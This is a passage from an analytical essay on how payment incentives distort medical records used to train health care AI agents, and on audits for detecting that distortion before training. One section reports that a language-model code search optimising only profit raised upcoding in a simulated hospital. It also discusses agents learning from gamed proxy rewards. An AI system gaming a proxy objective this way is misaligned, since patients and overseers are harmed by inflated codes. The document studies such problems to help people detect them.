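Singh and colleagues argue that aligned financial incentives are necessary for learning a reward that serves patients. They write that under fee-for-service or contracts that reward coding, the data will be misaligned however sophisticated the software is. Their clearest example of a suitable contract is ACCESS, the Medicare program on which they based their three-bonus reward.

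The long-term care hospitals give this argument some support, because an agent trained only on their discharges would have no evidence against discharging patients on day 27. But economists studying the same hospitals instead estimated the influence of payment and then changed or removed that influence.

Einav and colleagues modeled a hospital that decides each day whether to keep a patient. Its objective combines revenue, costs and other considerations, such as the patient's welfare. Because the researchers knew the payment schedule, they could use the jump in payment to estimate how strongly hospitals respond to money. They also had records from 2000 to 2002, when Medicare paid by the day. With the estimated model, they could simulate what hospitals would do under other payment rules.

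The same method could in principle work for an agent. Suppose a referral earns a clinic $200 more than starting the drug under one contract and $100 more under another, and that clinicians refer 70 percent of similar patients under the first and 55 percent under the second. The log odds of referral are 0.85 and 0.20, so each extra $100 adds 0.65. Without any extra payment, the log odds would be −0.45, so clinicians would refer only 39 percent of patients and start the drug for the rest, even though both contracts favored referral. If the assumptions hold, aligned incentives aren't strictly necessary for inferring the reward.

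One assumption is that clinicians under the two contracts are equally skilled. If the second organization had also trained its staff to start the drug, and the training explained half of the difference in the logarithms, untrained clinicians would still refer 55 percent of patients after the payment was removed. Singh and colleagues think the effects of payment and training are probably mixed in this way, because contracts shape what organizations teach and which services they build. They also believe that clinicians don't change their style to suit each patient's insurance, so they would compare organizations to separate the two effects.

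That belief doesn't hold everywhere. Coey's results suggest that treatment varies with what a patient's plan pays, and when staff at some long-term care hospitals discussed treatment plans, they reportedly had a printout of the date each patient's payment would jump. Where clinicians respond to each patient's payment, a designer can compare decisions within one organization, which makes differences in clinicians' training less of a problem.

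A designer who adjusts the reward for payment rules also has to decide what to remove. In simulations by Eliason and colleagues, abolishing the threshold shortened stays by about a week, but paying hospitals their costs plus 5 percent lengthened them. No payment rule is neutral, so the designer would have to remove revenue from the reward entirely. If the hospital's costs stayed in, the agent would send patients home too early to save money. With revenue and costs both removed, the reward would reflect the hospital's remaining aims, which include convenience and avoiding lawsuits as well as patients' health.

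An aligned contract avoids these calculations, but it has to reward everything that matters in the decisions the agent will make. A contract that pays for lower blood pressure gives clinicians no new reason to treat pain, so their choices about pain may still reflect older habits. Those habits can also take years to change, as they did after Medicare's 1997 fee changes. In Singh and colleagues' example of vanishing referrals, the organization already works under value-based care, the broad family of contracts that includes ACCESS. Aligned incentives are therefore not enough, and the authors don't say they are.

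I would choose adjustment when the data include what each option paid and payments vary for reasons unrelated to patients, as they did when the discharge threshold moved. If every clinician works under the same contract, there is nothing to compare, and a better contract would help more. As with the sepsis records, neither approach provides evidence about choices that clinicians rarely make.

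## How optimization and deployment feed back into the records

After an organization deploys an agent, the agent's choices affect what doctors and nurses record, and the next version learns from those records. A payment-driven error can then grow from one version to the next, even if the payment rule stays the same. The earlier examples mostly leave out this feedback because they treat the training records as fixed.

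### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied this loop in predictive software. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a health plan that expects to find heart failure in a group of members may send nurses to look for it.

Suppose doctors would record heart failure in 10 of every 100 members without outreach, and a plan trains its first model on those records. The plan sends out nurses in proportion to the cases the model predicts. Because each new diagnosis raises the plan's payment, the nurses look hard for the disease and add 5 codes for every 10 cases predicted. The first model predicts 10 cases, so the nurses add 5 and the records show 15. A second model, trained on the new records, predicts 15 cases. The nurses then add 7.5 to the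 doctors' 10, and the records show 17.5.

If the plan received no money for diagnoses, the nurses might add only 2 codes for every 10 predicted cases. The table compares the two invented situations.

| Heart failure codes per 100 members | Diagnoses raise payment | Diagnoses don't affect payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before outreach | 10 | 10 |
| After the first model | 15 | 12 |
| After the second model | 17.5 | 12.4 |
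| In the long run | 20 | 12.5 |

Payment accounts for 3 extra codes in the first round, 5.1 in the second and 7.5 in the long run, although nobody has become sicker.

The numbers settle at 20 because a model that predicts 20 cases leads the nurses to add 10 codes to the original 10. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. Retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. If the nurses added 12 codes for every 10 cases predicted, the records would show 22 cases, then 36.4, and so on until every member had the code. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly influence the data, a single stable model may not exist.

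A stable model can still be wrong. The model that predicts 20 cases would look perfectly accurate on new claims because the plan's nurses had produced the codes that matched its prediction.

Hardt (2026) gives a more optimistic result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. If the data contain a stable signal, suitably adjusted retraining converges to the direction of that signal, however strong the model's influence. But a payment rule that rewards the same diagnoses every year could leave a stable pattern in the records, so convergence wouldn't necessarily remove the rule's effect.

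An agent that chooses actions also determines which actions appear in the new data. In the earlier home-visit example, the agent always sends a nurse because of a $100 coding gain. After a year, the new records contain many more home visits and hardly any medication management, so the next version of the agent has even less evidence about medication management, the better action.

### A simulated hospital

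A payment rule can also push staff to change several things at once. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim. Its staff can respond to incentives in five ways: coding, patient selection, delay, effort, and triage (accepting, rejecting or postponing a patient, and requesting a bed).

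In each period, patients arrive at random with different levels of complexity and urgency. A coder assigns each patient to a billing group, which may be more severe than the true one. Care teams then decide whom to treat and how much effort to put in. Finally, the hospital collects payments, scores the teams and hands out bonuses. The teams' behavior follows from a payoff:

α × (revenue − cost) + β × health + θ × bonus − fatigue penalty

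Here α is the weight on profit, β the weight on patients' health, and θ the weight on the bonus. The coder weighs the extra payment for a more severe group against the expected audit penalty and an ethical reluctance to exaggerate.

Wang and colleagues tried 121 combinations of α and β, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They ran each combination 30 times for 200 periods. The table shows four of them.

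| Incentives | Complex patients rejected | Simple patients rejected | Upcoding | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (α = 0, β = 0) | 54% | 30% | 1% | 23 |
| Mostly profit (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) | 18% | 0% | 23% | 5,452 |
| Mostly quality (α = 0.2, β = 0.8) | 3% | 8% | 3% | 15 |
| Balanced (α = 0.5, β = 0.5) | 16% | 0.2% | 8% | 3,487 |

Profit incentives led to upcoding and rejection of complex patients, as the studies of real hospitals and plans also found. Quality incentives almost eliminated both but left the hospital nearly out of money, because teams kept spending on extra effort that barely improved health.

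The balanced hospital's teams delayed 29 percent of complex patients and only 1 percent of simple ones. The teams' performance scores correlated at −0.659 with patients' true health, so higher-scoring teams tended to produce less health. The score adds points for health but subtracts them for waiting, rejections and cost, and complex patients need expensive care. An agent that sent patients to the highest-scoring teams would often choose the wrong teams.

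### What happened when audits and bonuses increased

As Wang and colleagues raised the chance of an audit under balanced incentives, upcoding fell from 63.6 to 0.1 percent. But curbing upcoding more than doubled the teams' preference for simple cases, an effect Wang and colleagues call *pressure migration*. This is probably because inflated codes had covered the cost of some complex patients, and without that revenue the teams no longer wanted to treat them.

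An agent trained on records from the audited hospital would learn from more accurate diagnoses but fewer complex patients. A designer who checked only the codes would think the data had improved. Brown and colleagues found a comparable shift in Medicare, where better risk adjustment changed which patients were profitable but did not end selection.

Larger bonuses made the performance score a worse guide to health. The correlation between the score and true health was −0.447 with no bonuses and −0.839 with the largest bonus pool. The score was already misleading without bonuses, and bonuses gave teams more reason to act on it. Teams compete for shares of the pool, and under balanced incentives, teams with low scores accepted simple patients more readily than complex ones.

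A correlation may be strongly negative even when the differences in health are small. Across all 121 combinations of incentives, average health ranged only from 0.95 to 1.02 on the simulator's scale. However, the simulator measures health as a result of treatment, so these averages leave out any harm to people the teams turned away.

The score also caused problems when the hospital used it to allocate capacity. Wang and colleagues kept total capacity constant but let the hospital move part of it to high-scoring teams. Average waits rose from 1.88 to 2.23 periods because the capacity didn't go to the teams with the longest lines. When the hospital divided the same capacity in fixed shares, waits did not rise.

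### Searching for better rules

Wang and colleagues then used a language model to search for better hospital rules, written as a short program that a person can read line by line. The language model edits the program, the simulator scores the new version, and the search keeps the edits that score well. Each main search ran for 200 rounds, and the researchers tested the winning program on new simulated patients.

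In one search, the score depended only on profit. In another, it combined the hospital's funds and reputation and subtracted penalties for upcoding, rejections, long waits, delays for complex patients and insolvency.

| Objective | Program | Upcoding | Patients rejected | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Hand-written | 75.8% | 6.8% | 7,288 |
| Profit | After search | 80.7% | 6.8% | 7,354 |
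| Mixed | Best hand-written | 0% | 5.8% | 5,446 |
| Mixed | After search | 0% | 3.3% | 5,481 |

The profit search raised upcoding by about 5 percentage points but increased funds by less than 1 percent. A search with no penalty for upcoding will increase it even when the financial gain is small.

The program from the mixed search eliminated upcoding and halved rejections, but its funds were only about three quarters of the hand-written profit program's. This is partly because the mixed objective counts the logarithm of funds, so at these levels, losing a quarter of the funds lowers that part of the reward by only about 3 percent.

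The best hand-written program already had no upcoding and almost the same funds, though Wang and colleagues credit the search with these results. The search mainly reduced rejections, from 5.8 to 3.3 percent, while waits grew slightly longer. When it started from a single neutral program instead of a varied library of nine, it did not improve on that program.

The search could also rewrite the coder's own decision rule. The winning program subtracts 100 points from any billing group that exaggerates complexity by more than a set amount, which makes large exaggerations practically impossible. A real administrator can't change coders' motives this way, though they can order coders to be honest.

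Distortion also shifted from delays to rejections during a longer search of 300 rounds. As the gap in delays between complex and simple patients shrank from 0.328 to 0.238, the share of patients rejected rose from 2.2 to 4.9 percent. The penalties covered both problems, but trading one for the other still improved the search's objective.

All of this is code search over behavior rules that the researchers wrote by hand. The simulated staff don't work out the best response to each new rule, as real staff might over several years. The researchers based the behavior rules on economic theory and checked that the simulator reproduced nine known patterns, including the shift from coding to selection under audits, but they didn't calibrate it to any real hospital. The simulation shows how an audit could make selection worse, but doesn't predict by how much in practice. It also includes no agent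 that trains on the hospital's past records, so it tests how rules change behavior but not how an error grows through retraining.

### Software that writes notes and codes

Many hospitals now use software that changes the records directly. Ambient scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note. Other tools search the medical record for conditions to put on the claim. Both kinds affect the data a care agent would learn from, although neither chooses a patient's care. Vendors also advertise the tools' effect on revenue. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding, quotes a 2025 announcement by Ambience Healthcare that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance", meaning it helps providers collect payment.

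The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of 31 insurance companies that cover more than 100 million people. In September 2026, it estimated that more intense coding of hospital stays cost its members an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, without a matching increase in care. That is less than $5 a year for each person covered.

According to Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, about $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for the hospital stay. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Hospitals also diagnosed anemia more often but didn't give more blood transfusions, a common treatment for it.

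The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association found that coding intensity rose while hospitals were adopting AI tools, but this doesn't establish that the tools caused the increase. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the association, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity". The association's members also have a financial interest in showing that the codes are inflated, because they pay the hospitals' bills.

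The association's research on childbirth from earlier in the year found that, at some hospitals, the code for anemia after sudden blood loss rose from 4 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2025, while transfusions barely changed (Fortune, 2026). The association's analysts attributed the more intense coding mainly to ambient listening tools and closely related AI tools (BenefitsPRO, 2026).

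An audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is better evidence of false codes than the flat transfusion rate is, though that system is probably not typical.

### Are the new codes more accurate?

Hospitals say their patients really are sicker and that the software helps record it. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an aging population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals. The association also accuses insurers of exaggerating their members' illnesses while cutting payments to hospitals for sick patients. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that vendors similarly say their tools correct years of incomplete documentation.

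Part of the hospitals' evidence is circular. The fact sheet cites a 5 percent rise from 2019 to 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But the index depends on how hospitals assign patients to billing groups, so more intense coding would also raise it. Evidence from test results or from doctors who don't know what the hospital billed would be more convincing.

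The insurers' main test can also cast doubt on accurate diagnoses. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*, written for coding specialists, argues that insurers misunderstand the requirements for reporting a secondary diagnosis. Doctors may monitor mild anemia or treat it with iron, so a diagnosis without a transfusion isn't necessarily false. The diagnosis may still raise the bill while changing the patient's care very little.

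Independent research links scribes to higher revenue but hasn't settled the cause. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). According to UCSF, doctors who adopted a scribe saw 2.8 percent more patients, and insurers denied their claims no more often than other doctors'. Advisory Board (2026) reports that the adopters also brought in about $3,000 more a year. Holmgren says it is unclear how much of the gain comes from additional services and how much from changes in coding. The study covered one health system, and the doctors volunteered to use the scribes early, so they may differ from their colleagues.

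A larger study in JAMA followed scribe use at five American hospitals for more than two years. Clinicians spent about 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, according to Mass General Brigham, some of whose researchers helped lead the study. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that visits rose 1.7 percent and that the associated revenue was about $167 per clinician per month. The study did not measure whether diagnoses were correct, so its results can't confirm or refute the insurers' estimate for hospital stays.

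Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate and had previously gone unrecorded. He added that some raise the payment without influencing the patient's care. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all privately acknowledge that scribes increase coding intensity. The software has probably increased the number of recorded diagnoses, but nobody has shown how many of the additional ones are accurate or how much of the $942 million the software caused.

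A hospital could separate the effect of scribe software from the effect of payment by giving the software to a random half of its doctors. If the software added more diagnoses for patients whose insurers pay for them than for equally sick patients whose insurers don't, payment would be a likely cause. If the increase were the same for both groups, the software would just be recording more, unless the hospital had set it up to use the same approach for everyone.

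### When the next agent learns from these records

None of the field studies examined an agent trained on the new records, so the effects described here are inferred. Suppose an outreach agent calls new mothers whose records show anemia. At the hospital system with the steepest rise, fewer than one in five of those calls would reach a woman who met the clinical criteria. The calls would appear to do little good on average, so the next version of the agent might stop making them, even to women who need treatment.

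A similar problem could affect the sepsis agents discussed earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War* reports a complaint by Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, that in some places people who come to the emergency room with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis". Centene has the same financial interest as the Blue Cross companies. But if London is right, the sepsis records now include many people who would have recovered with little treatment. An agent that couldn't distinguish them from patients with severe sepsis might rate mild treatment as effective for both.

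The coding software can also learn to repeat its own mistakes if a vendor retrains it on claims that insurers have paid, because every false code that an insurer accepted counts as a correct example. Checking those codes against the medical record may not help if the same software drafted the note. A doctor should review the draft, but Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells AI software for health care administration, told CNBC that people are "in danger of trusting it too much".

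Insurers, meanwhile, have begun to change the payments in the record. Advisory Board reports that many now look for unusual numbers of bills for the two most complex levels of office visit and pay for those visits at one level lower. The hospital association says insurers often make these reductions automatically, without reading the medical documentation. If an agent's reward used the amount paid, a doctor would look cheaper once an insurer began reducing the payments, even though patients were receiving the same care. A designer who combines several years of claims therefore needs to know when each hospital began using AI to write codes and when each insurer began making these reductions.

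## Auditing the data and the reward before training

A designer can look for payment-driven error before training an agent, because the records already exist and the reward is a formula applied to them. A reward audit tests whether a proxy reward, or a policy trained on it, follows payment where it should follow the true objective. The six tests below need only the data and the reward. Researchers have used most of them on payment records or on rewards outside health care, but nobody appears to have used any of them on the reward of a health care agent.

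| Test | What the designer compares | Closest real use |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance table | Each term in the reward with the people who record it and earn from it | None; this is a proposal |
| Unpaid outcomes | The health of patients with equal rewards | Risk scores of Medicare Advantage plans |
| Payment change | Records from before and after a new payment rule | Hospital codes after Medicare's 1988 price change |
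| Same clinician, different payers | One clinician's patients under different contracts | Heart attack treatment under private plans |
| Causal ranking | Similar patients in different plans | Diagnosis rates of Medicare Advantage contracts |
| Reward distance | Two reward functions | Learned rewards for simulated tasks |

### Where each number comes from

The easiest test is a table with one row for each term in the reward. To fill it in, the designer needs the reward formula, a description of the data, and the contracts of everyone who contributes to the records. The example table describes an invented outreach agent.

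| Term in the reward | Data field | Who records it | Who earns from it | What a missing value can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each emergency visit | Hospital claim | Hospital billing office | The hospital; an outreach company with a shared-savings contract earns more without the visit | No visit, a late claim, or a member who left |
| Points for a lower risk score | Diagnosis codes | Doctors, coders and the plan's chart reviewers | The plan, and any practice that shares its revenue | No disease, no appointment, or a disease nobody coded |
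| Bonus for lower blood pressure | Cuff reading | The patient or clinic staff | An organization with a contract like ACCESS | No reading, whatever the pressure |
| Penalty for staff time | Outreach log | Outreach worker | The outreach company, when the time is short | A call nobody logged |

The designer can then calculate how much each row contributes to the difference in reward between actions. Suppose phone calls score 0.12 points per member higher than home visits, and 0.09 of that comes from the risk-score term. Three quarters of the advantage of phone calls then depends on codes that earn the plan money, so the designer should examine those codes first.

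Diagnosis codes need several rows because they reach the record by different routes. A plan's chart reviewers add diagnoses and rarely delete them, according to Healthcare Economist (2024), a blog that summarized a study of 2019 claims. Errors from chart reviews are therefore mostly extra diagnoses, and they won't average out. Some of these diagnoses are not linked to a visit. CMS tried to match 88.8 million such "unlinked" records from 2023 to a visit with the same patient and billing provider within three days, and found no match for about 85 percent.

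The table shows who has a motive but not whether anyone acted on it. It can also miss confidential contract terms, and it has no row for the patients a plan avoided.

### Patients with equal rewards

The next test is whether patients with the same reward differ in health. The designer needs an outcome that nobody in the data earns money from, such as deaths, laboratory values, survey answers or the judgment of independent doctors who read the charts. The designer then sorts patients into bands of equal reward, or of equal value on one term of the reward, and compares the outcome within each band across plans or clinics.

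Suppose two plans both have members with a risk score of 1.5. Over the next year, 50 of every 1,000 such members die in Plan A and 40 in Plan B. If Plan A's members with a score of 1.2 also die at a rate of 40 per 1,000, then Plan B's members with a score of 1.5 seem to be about as healthy as Plan A's members with a score of 1.2. Plan B's scores would be about 25 percent too high by Plan A's standard.

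*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) used death rates in a similar way to estimate how inflated each contract's risk scores were in 2014. The average was 8.4 percent, and estimates for the 20 largest contracts ranged from 1.1 to 22.2 percent.

If the designer compares only deaths, a plan that keeps its sick members alive can look the same as one that exaggerates their illness, so the designer should check other outcomes too. Comparing deaths also requires many members. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 50 and 40 deaths per 1,000 requires about 6,700 members in the band from each plan. Basu and colleagues built their Medicaid agent from the records of 3,175 members in total.

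Laboratory values change sooner, but they exist only for people whose doctors ordered a test, and surveys miss people who don't answer. Independent reviewers can catch codes that the clinical note doesn't support, but coding software may have drafted that note. Payment can also come to depend on an outcome. ACCESS now pays participating organizations for lower blood pressure and blood sugar, so neither measure is an independent check on them.

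A simpler version of the test needs no outcome data. *Comparing diagnostic coding intensity for Medicare Advantage and fee for service* (2019) scored patients with two diagnosis-based systems, only one of which sets Medicare Advantage payments. In data from 2010 through 2014, the two systems scored traditional Medicare patients similarly, but the one not used for payment gave Medicare Advantage members significantly lower scores than the other did. The gap probably understates the problem, because a diagnosis added to raise payment can raise both scores.

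### When the payment rule changes

If a payment rule changes and patients' health doesn't, a good reward should stay the same. The designer can check part of this with a single year of records by computing the reward twice, once with the old payment formula and once with the new one. The patients and their diagnoses are identical, so any difference comes from the formula.

CMS published the figures for such a comparison while considering new weights for 2027, which it decided not to adopt. The weight for skin conditions would have risen by 42.9 percent, mainly because Medicare had been spending heavily on skin substitutes for wounds. When CMS repeated the calculation with skin substitute prices cut by 90 percent, the weight rose by only 9.5 percent. Risk scores for members with skin conditions would have risen 8.1 percent with the original prices and fallen 1.3 percent with the lower ones.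 An agent rewarded for lower scores would therefore have had its reward fall or rise for the same patients, depending on the price of skin substitutes.

A new rule can also change what people record, and measuring that takes data from before and after. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares diagnosis codes that lost their payment with codes that kept it:

payment effect = (change in dropped codes) − (change in retained codes)

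Suppose that after a rule change, dropped codes fall by 12 percent, retained codes fall by 2 percent, and hospital admissions stay the same. The effect is −12 − (−2) = −10 percentage points. Whatever reduced the retained codes, such as fewer office visits, presumably reduced the dropped codes too, so the subtraction removes its effect. The steady admissions suggest that members did not become healthier.

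The same subtraction works for a reward. Suppose 1,000 members have 500 diagnoses under codes that the payment rule dropped and 1,000 under codes it retained, and an agent earns a point for each diagnosis that disappears. If the first group falls by 12 percent and the second by 2 percent, the agent earns 60 + 20 = 80 points. It would have earned 30 if both groups had fallen by 2 percent, so the other 50 points come from the payment rule.

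This assumes that use of the two groups of codes would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That may be wrong, because payers choose which codes to drop. When CMS introduced V28, it dropped codes that seemed easy to exploit, and their use may already have been growing faster than that of other codes. Several years of earlier data would show whether it was. Coders might also replace a dropped code with a similar retained one, and the formula would then count one substitution twice. But if a plan cancels its chart reviews because they no longer pay, use of retained codes also falls and the formula understates the effect.

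A second comparison group, such as traditional Medicare, helps. Suppose dropped codes also fell by 3 percent there and retained codes by 1 percent. That difference of −2 points can't come from Medicare Advantage payments, so subtracting it leaves −8 points. The comparison patients should have doctors who don't gain from higher risk scores, which excludes patients in accountable care organizations. For this reason, the study that Healthcare Economist summarized used traditional Medicare patients outside those organizations as its key comparison group.

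V28 is a good opportunity for this test. Because it was phased in and payments lag diagnoses by a year, the last diagnoses to count only under the old formula date from 2022, and the first to count only under V28 date from 2025. Both formulas applied to diagnoses from 2023 and 2024, so a designer should not use those two years as the before and after. CMS is keeping V28 for 2027, which gives researchers another year of diagnoses under the same formula. HFMA, an association for health care finance professionals, says new weights could still arrive in 2028 or later.

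If payment drives the codes, the insurers that stood to lose the most from V28 should have changed their coding the most. Adler and colleagues suggest a related study comparing the actual change in coding with the CMS officials' estimate, which assumed insurers wouldn't respond.

CMS's 2027 rule against counting unlinked chart-review diagnoses allows a more precise test, because it makes an exception for members who were in another company's Medicare Advantage plan the year before, but not for people who come from traditional Medicare. CMS estimates in its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) that the rule will lower payments by 1.53 percent, or 1.78 percent without the exception. Excluding diagnoses from audio-only calls has an average effect of 0 percent, which is too small to study this way.

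The exception creates a comparison group, because an unlinked diagnosis still earns the plan money for a member who changed companies but not for one who stayed. A designer could compare how diagnoses changed in the two groups between 2025 and 2026. The comparison should cover all diagnoses, not just unlinked ones, because CMS expects plans to link many of the unlinked ones to a visit or to report the missing visit. If the total stays the same, the rule has changed only how diagnoses reach the record. If it falls only among members who stayed, payment was probably producing the lost codes. Plans have until at least January 31, 2028, to submit the data, so the counts won't be final before then.

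Researchers can also compare organizations that respond to money to different degrees. *Too Sick to be True?* compares for-profit and nonprofit nursing facilities after a change in how Medicare pays them, and looks closely at five conditions that are sensitive to how staff document them. A larger response at for-profit facilities would suggest that payment played a role, but the comparison would miss any response that both groups shared.

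### One clinician's patients under several payers

Payment rules rarely change at a convenient time, but many clinicians work under several of them on the same day. If the records identify the clinician and the payer, a designer can compute

difference = average reward under payer A − average reward under payer B

for each clinician's patients, after adjusting for age and earlier illness, and then average the differences over all clinicians. Training, skill and local habits mostly cancel out because the same person treated both groups. Coey's study of heart attacks used this kind of comparison for treatments, but not for a reward.

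Comparing diagnosis rates between plans can mislead a designer who looks only at the final record. Suppose a doctor has 100 similar patients in each of two plans. The first plan shares its revenue with the practice, and the doctor records heart failure in 14 of its members. The second pays a fee per visit, and the doctor records heart failure in 10. The second plan's chart reviewers then find 4 more cases, so both plans end up with 14 even though payment influenced both numbers. This is a realistic problem because chart reviews matter more when doctors' own pay gives them little reason to code in detail. Separating the diagnoses by route, as in the provenance table, would reveal payment's influence.

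A doctor might also treat and code everyone the same way, following whichever contract covers the most patients. The difference would again be zero, and the designer might wrongly conclude that payment had no effect. A nonzero difference is more informative, provided the plans haven't attracted different kinds of patients.

### Ranking plans by how much they game

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, asked how an auditor could identify the plans that exaggerate diagnoses the most without knowing anyone's true health. In their model, plan p chooses the share of members to report as having a disease, d, to maximize

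R(d) − λₚ × c(d − dₚ*)

Here dₚ* is the share who truly have the disease and R is the payment. The function c is the cost of exaggerating, such as the effort of producing evidence or the risk of a fine, and it rises faster as the exaggeration grows. The number λₚ (lambda) is the plan's reluctance to game, so a plan with a low λₚ exaggerates more.

They first prove that nobody can calculate λₚ from the reported share alone. With payment R(d) = d and cost c(x) = x², the plan's best choice is to report

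d = dₚ* + 1 ÷ (2λₚ)

If a plan reports that 10 percent of its members have diabetes, it might have no diabetic members and a λₚ of 5. It might also have 5 percent and a λₚ of 10, or 9 percent and a λₚ of 50. All three fit the reported figure, so the data only show that λₚ is at least 5. To find its exact value, the auditor would have to know the true share.

Ranking plans by this minimum can misidentify which plan exaggerates more. In an example from the paper, the first plan has a λₚ of 10 and a true rate of 5 percent, so it reports 10 percent. The second has a λₚ of 30 and sicker members, with a true rate of 12 percent, and reports about 14 percent. The minimum is 5 for the first plan and 3.66 for the second, which makes the second look like the worse offender even though it exaggerates by less than 2 points and the first by 5.

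But the auditor can still rank the plans correctly by comparing what each would have reported about the same people. With the first plan's members, the second plan would have reported 5 percent plus 1 ÷ 60, or about 6.7 percent. The first plan reported 10 percent, so it is more willing to game. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this ordering always matches the ordering of λₚ. The auditor estimates the second plan's hypothetical rate from similar patients in the two plans, as if the choice of plan were a medical treatment and the diagnosis were its effect.

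The method depends on demanding assumptions. The data must include everything that affects both a person's choice of plan and the diagnosis, and every type of patient must have some chance of being in every plan. All plans must face the same payment and the same basic cost of exaggerating. Most importantly, gaming must explain every remaining difference between plans. A plan that finds diabetes other plans overlook would rank as a worse offender, so the method ranks plans by coding intensity rather than by gaming alone.

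In simulations with 20 plans where healthier and sicker people chose different plans, the best version of the causal method used seven audits to find an average of 86 percent of the five worst offenders. A method that looks for unusual records found 52 percent, and auditing the plans with the highest reported rates was worse than picking at random. When members didn't differ between plans, the causal method had no advantage over the search for unusual records. All of these simulations were designed so that the method's assumptions were true.

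The test on real Medicare claims is much less informative. Claims from private insurers are hard to get, so the researchers used claims from 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and ranked states instead of plans. They ranked states by their rate of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, adjusted for people's characteristics and diagnoses in 2018. They then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care and found that states with more for-profit providers tended to rank higher. The strongest of these correlations was 0.294 (p = 0.036), for the for-profit share of outpatient physical therapy and speech providers. The other four of the five strongest positive correlations didn't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, which about five of 104 comparisons would reach by chance. Doctors in traditional Medicare also have little reason to exaggerate diabetes. I would not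 count this as evidence that the method detects gaming.

Two later papers from overlapping teams are more convincing. In *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ranked 427 real Medicare Advantage contracts. They followed 128,455 people who left traditional Medicare for a private plan in 2019, because plans had no influence on how these people's earlier diagnoses were coded. They compared contracts only within the same local market and adjusted for members' earlier risk scores. They then combined the markets' results with a Bradley–Terry model, which can rank competitors that haven't all faced one another.

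Even within Los Angeles County, the adjusted rate of diabetes with complications ranged from 13 to 18 percent. The final ranking correlated only weakly with a ranking by average risk score (0.191, where 1 means identical order). Members of highly ranked contracts were also less likely to receive treatments that matched their diagnoses. This suggests that some of the extra diagnoses were false or too mild to need treatment, although a plan that skimps on care would produce the same pattern. Half of the contracts had 49 or fewer people in the sample, so any one contract's rank may be uncertain. The published ranking omits the contracts' names, so a designer would have to repeat the analysis to learn which records to distrust.

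Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, went further and estimated how many codes are false. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because they added two kinds of information, an outcome that false codes can't affect and a set of records they assume to be honest. For people with a given code, the share of false codes is

(τ′ − τ) ÷ δ′

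In the honest records, τ′ is how much the disease raises the death rate among patients like those with the code, and δ′ is how much it raises the rate among patients like those without the code. In the plan's records, τ is how much higher the death rate is among members with the code than among similar members without it. Suppose τ′ and δ′ are both 10 percentage points but τ is only 6. Healthy members with the code have reduced the difference by 40 percent, which means that 40 percent of the codes are false.

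The researchers treated traditional Medicare records as honestly coded and again studied people who switched to private plans. As a check, they included two diagnosis categories that don't affect payment. The estimated share of false codes was statistically indistinguishable from zero in those categories and significantly above zero in both categories that do affect payment. One of the payment categories was malnutrition, which CMS later removed from its formula.

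The method can overestimate false codes for diseases that range from mild to severe. If a plan looks harder for heart failure and finds milder cases, those members are less likely to die, and the formula counts some of these real patients as false codes. Comparing the result with unpaid diagnoses wouldn't reveal this error, because plans have no reason to look harder for those. The method also needs a disease that kills many people within a year. The researchers considered only categories that raised the death rate by more than 10 percentage points, which probably rules out obesity and most diabetes. If a disease raised the death rate by 1 point instead of 10, the same sampling error in the death rates would make the estimate ten times less precise.

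None of these studies includes a reward, but a designer could compare rewards instead of diagnoses to see which plans' records give the highest rewards to similar patients. This would show where the reward depends on who kept the records, but not which plan's records were right.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The remaining test compares two reward functions directly. Simple subtraction doesn't work, because doubling a reward or adding a potential-based term changes its numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solved this with a measure called EPIC. It first replaces each reward R with

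R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random, and E means the average over those draws. Any potential-based term cancels out of this expression. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations and computes

distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

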